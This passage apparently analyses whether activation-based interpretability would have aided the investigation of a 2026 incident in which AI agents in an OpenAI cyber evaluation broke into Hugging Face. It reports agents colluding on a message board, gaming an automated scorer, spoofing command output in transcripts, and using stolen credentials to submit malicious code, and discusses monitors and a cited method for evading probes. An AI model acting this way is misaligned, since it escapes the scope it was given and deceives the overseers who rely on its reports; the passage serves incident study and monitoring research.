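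The opposite error is leaving a useful tool unused. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer.

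Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They did not list activations among their main data sources. Henry searched METR's 91-page account and found no mention of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic", and reports the same for OpenAI's 51-page account.

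An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. METR could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Investigators needed access to the model but not activations recorded at the time, since anyone with a model's weights can recompute its activations by running it over a saved transcript.

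Without that access, the investigators also couldn't rerun the agents under different conditions. A reader complained about this in the comments on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. Changing the instructions and checking whether they still joined the attack would have tested the agents' motives without any interpretability method.

Some transcripts were also misleading. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to replace part of the system that ran their commands. The transcript then showed one command while the computer ran another. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such spoofing in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These were all small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler cases.

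Activations would not have revealed which commands the computer actually ran. But this kind of spoofing would not have corrupted activations recomputed later, because the transcript still contained the text the model had written and read.

Activations might have added little to the main findings anyway, because the agents discussed their cheating openly in their written reasoning. Activations would have been more useful for questions the reasoning left open. In the cases METR saw, agents who wrote about altering transcripts wanted to fool the scorer, not people. A probe or an NLA might have found signs of an unstated intention to deceive people, but those signs would have needed confirmation.

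Describing every activation would also have been impractical. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would require 1.3 billion descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing average activations over as many as 256 tokens before describing them, which would still leave about five million descriptions. Averaging also hides brief signals. In their tests, it made a secret word harder to find, but made invented facts easier to detect until the averaging window became longer than the invented passage.

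METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attacking agents, do most of the reading. Sol often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. METR noticed no deliberate lies by Sol but was not confident that it would have caught them. Investigators could also have run deception probes on Sol, although these miss many lies.

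### The cost of unused tools

OpenAI had simpler ways to notice the problem before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, which responders traced to agents using a message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. An internal team had seen an agent using the board a month earlier.

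OpenAI also has a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it was not running. According to a passage from OpenAI's report that Henry quotes, this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar claim about the safeguards on its public products, and the company plans more monitoring of written reasoning. Both claims are the company's own judgments after the fact. Staff had received an earlier alert and did not stop the evaluation, so another alert might not have led them to stop it either.

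It is harder to say whether activation monitoring would have helped. OpenAI describes activation probes as part of its internal monitoring, but that description does not show that it had working probes for the research model in July. Henry also cites Google DeepMind's view that most interpretability techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents that reason at length. He adds that Bailey and colleagues reduced one probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training to do so.

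An unreliable monitor can still be worth running. Suppose a monitor has a 30% chance of warning people early enough to prevent an incident that would cost $10 million. If people always act on correct warnings, the monitor is worth up to $3 million in compute and staff time, including time lost to false alarms. If they dismiss two out of three correct warnings, perhaps because earlier alarms were false, it is worth only $1 million.
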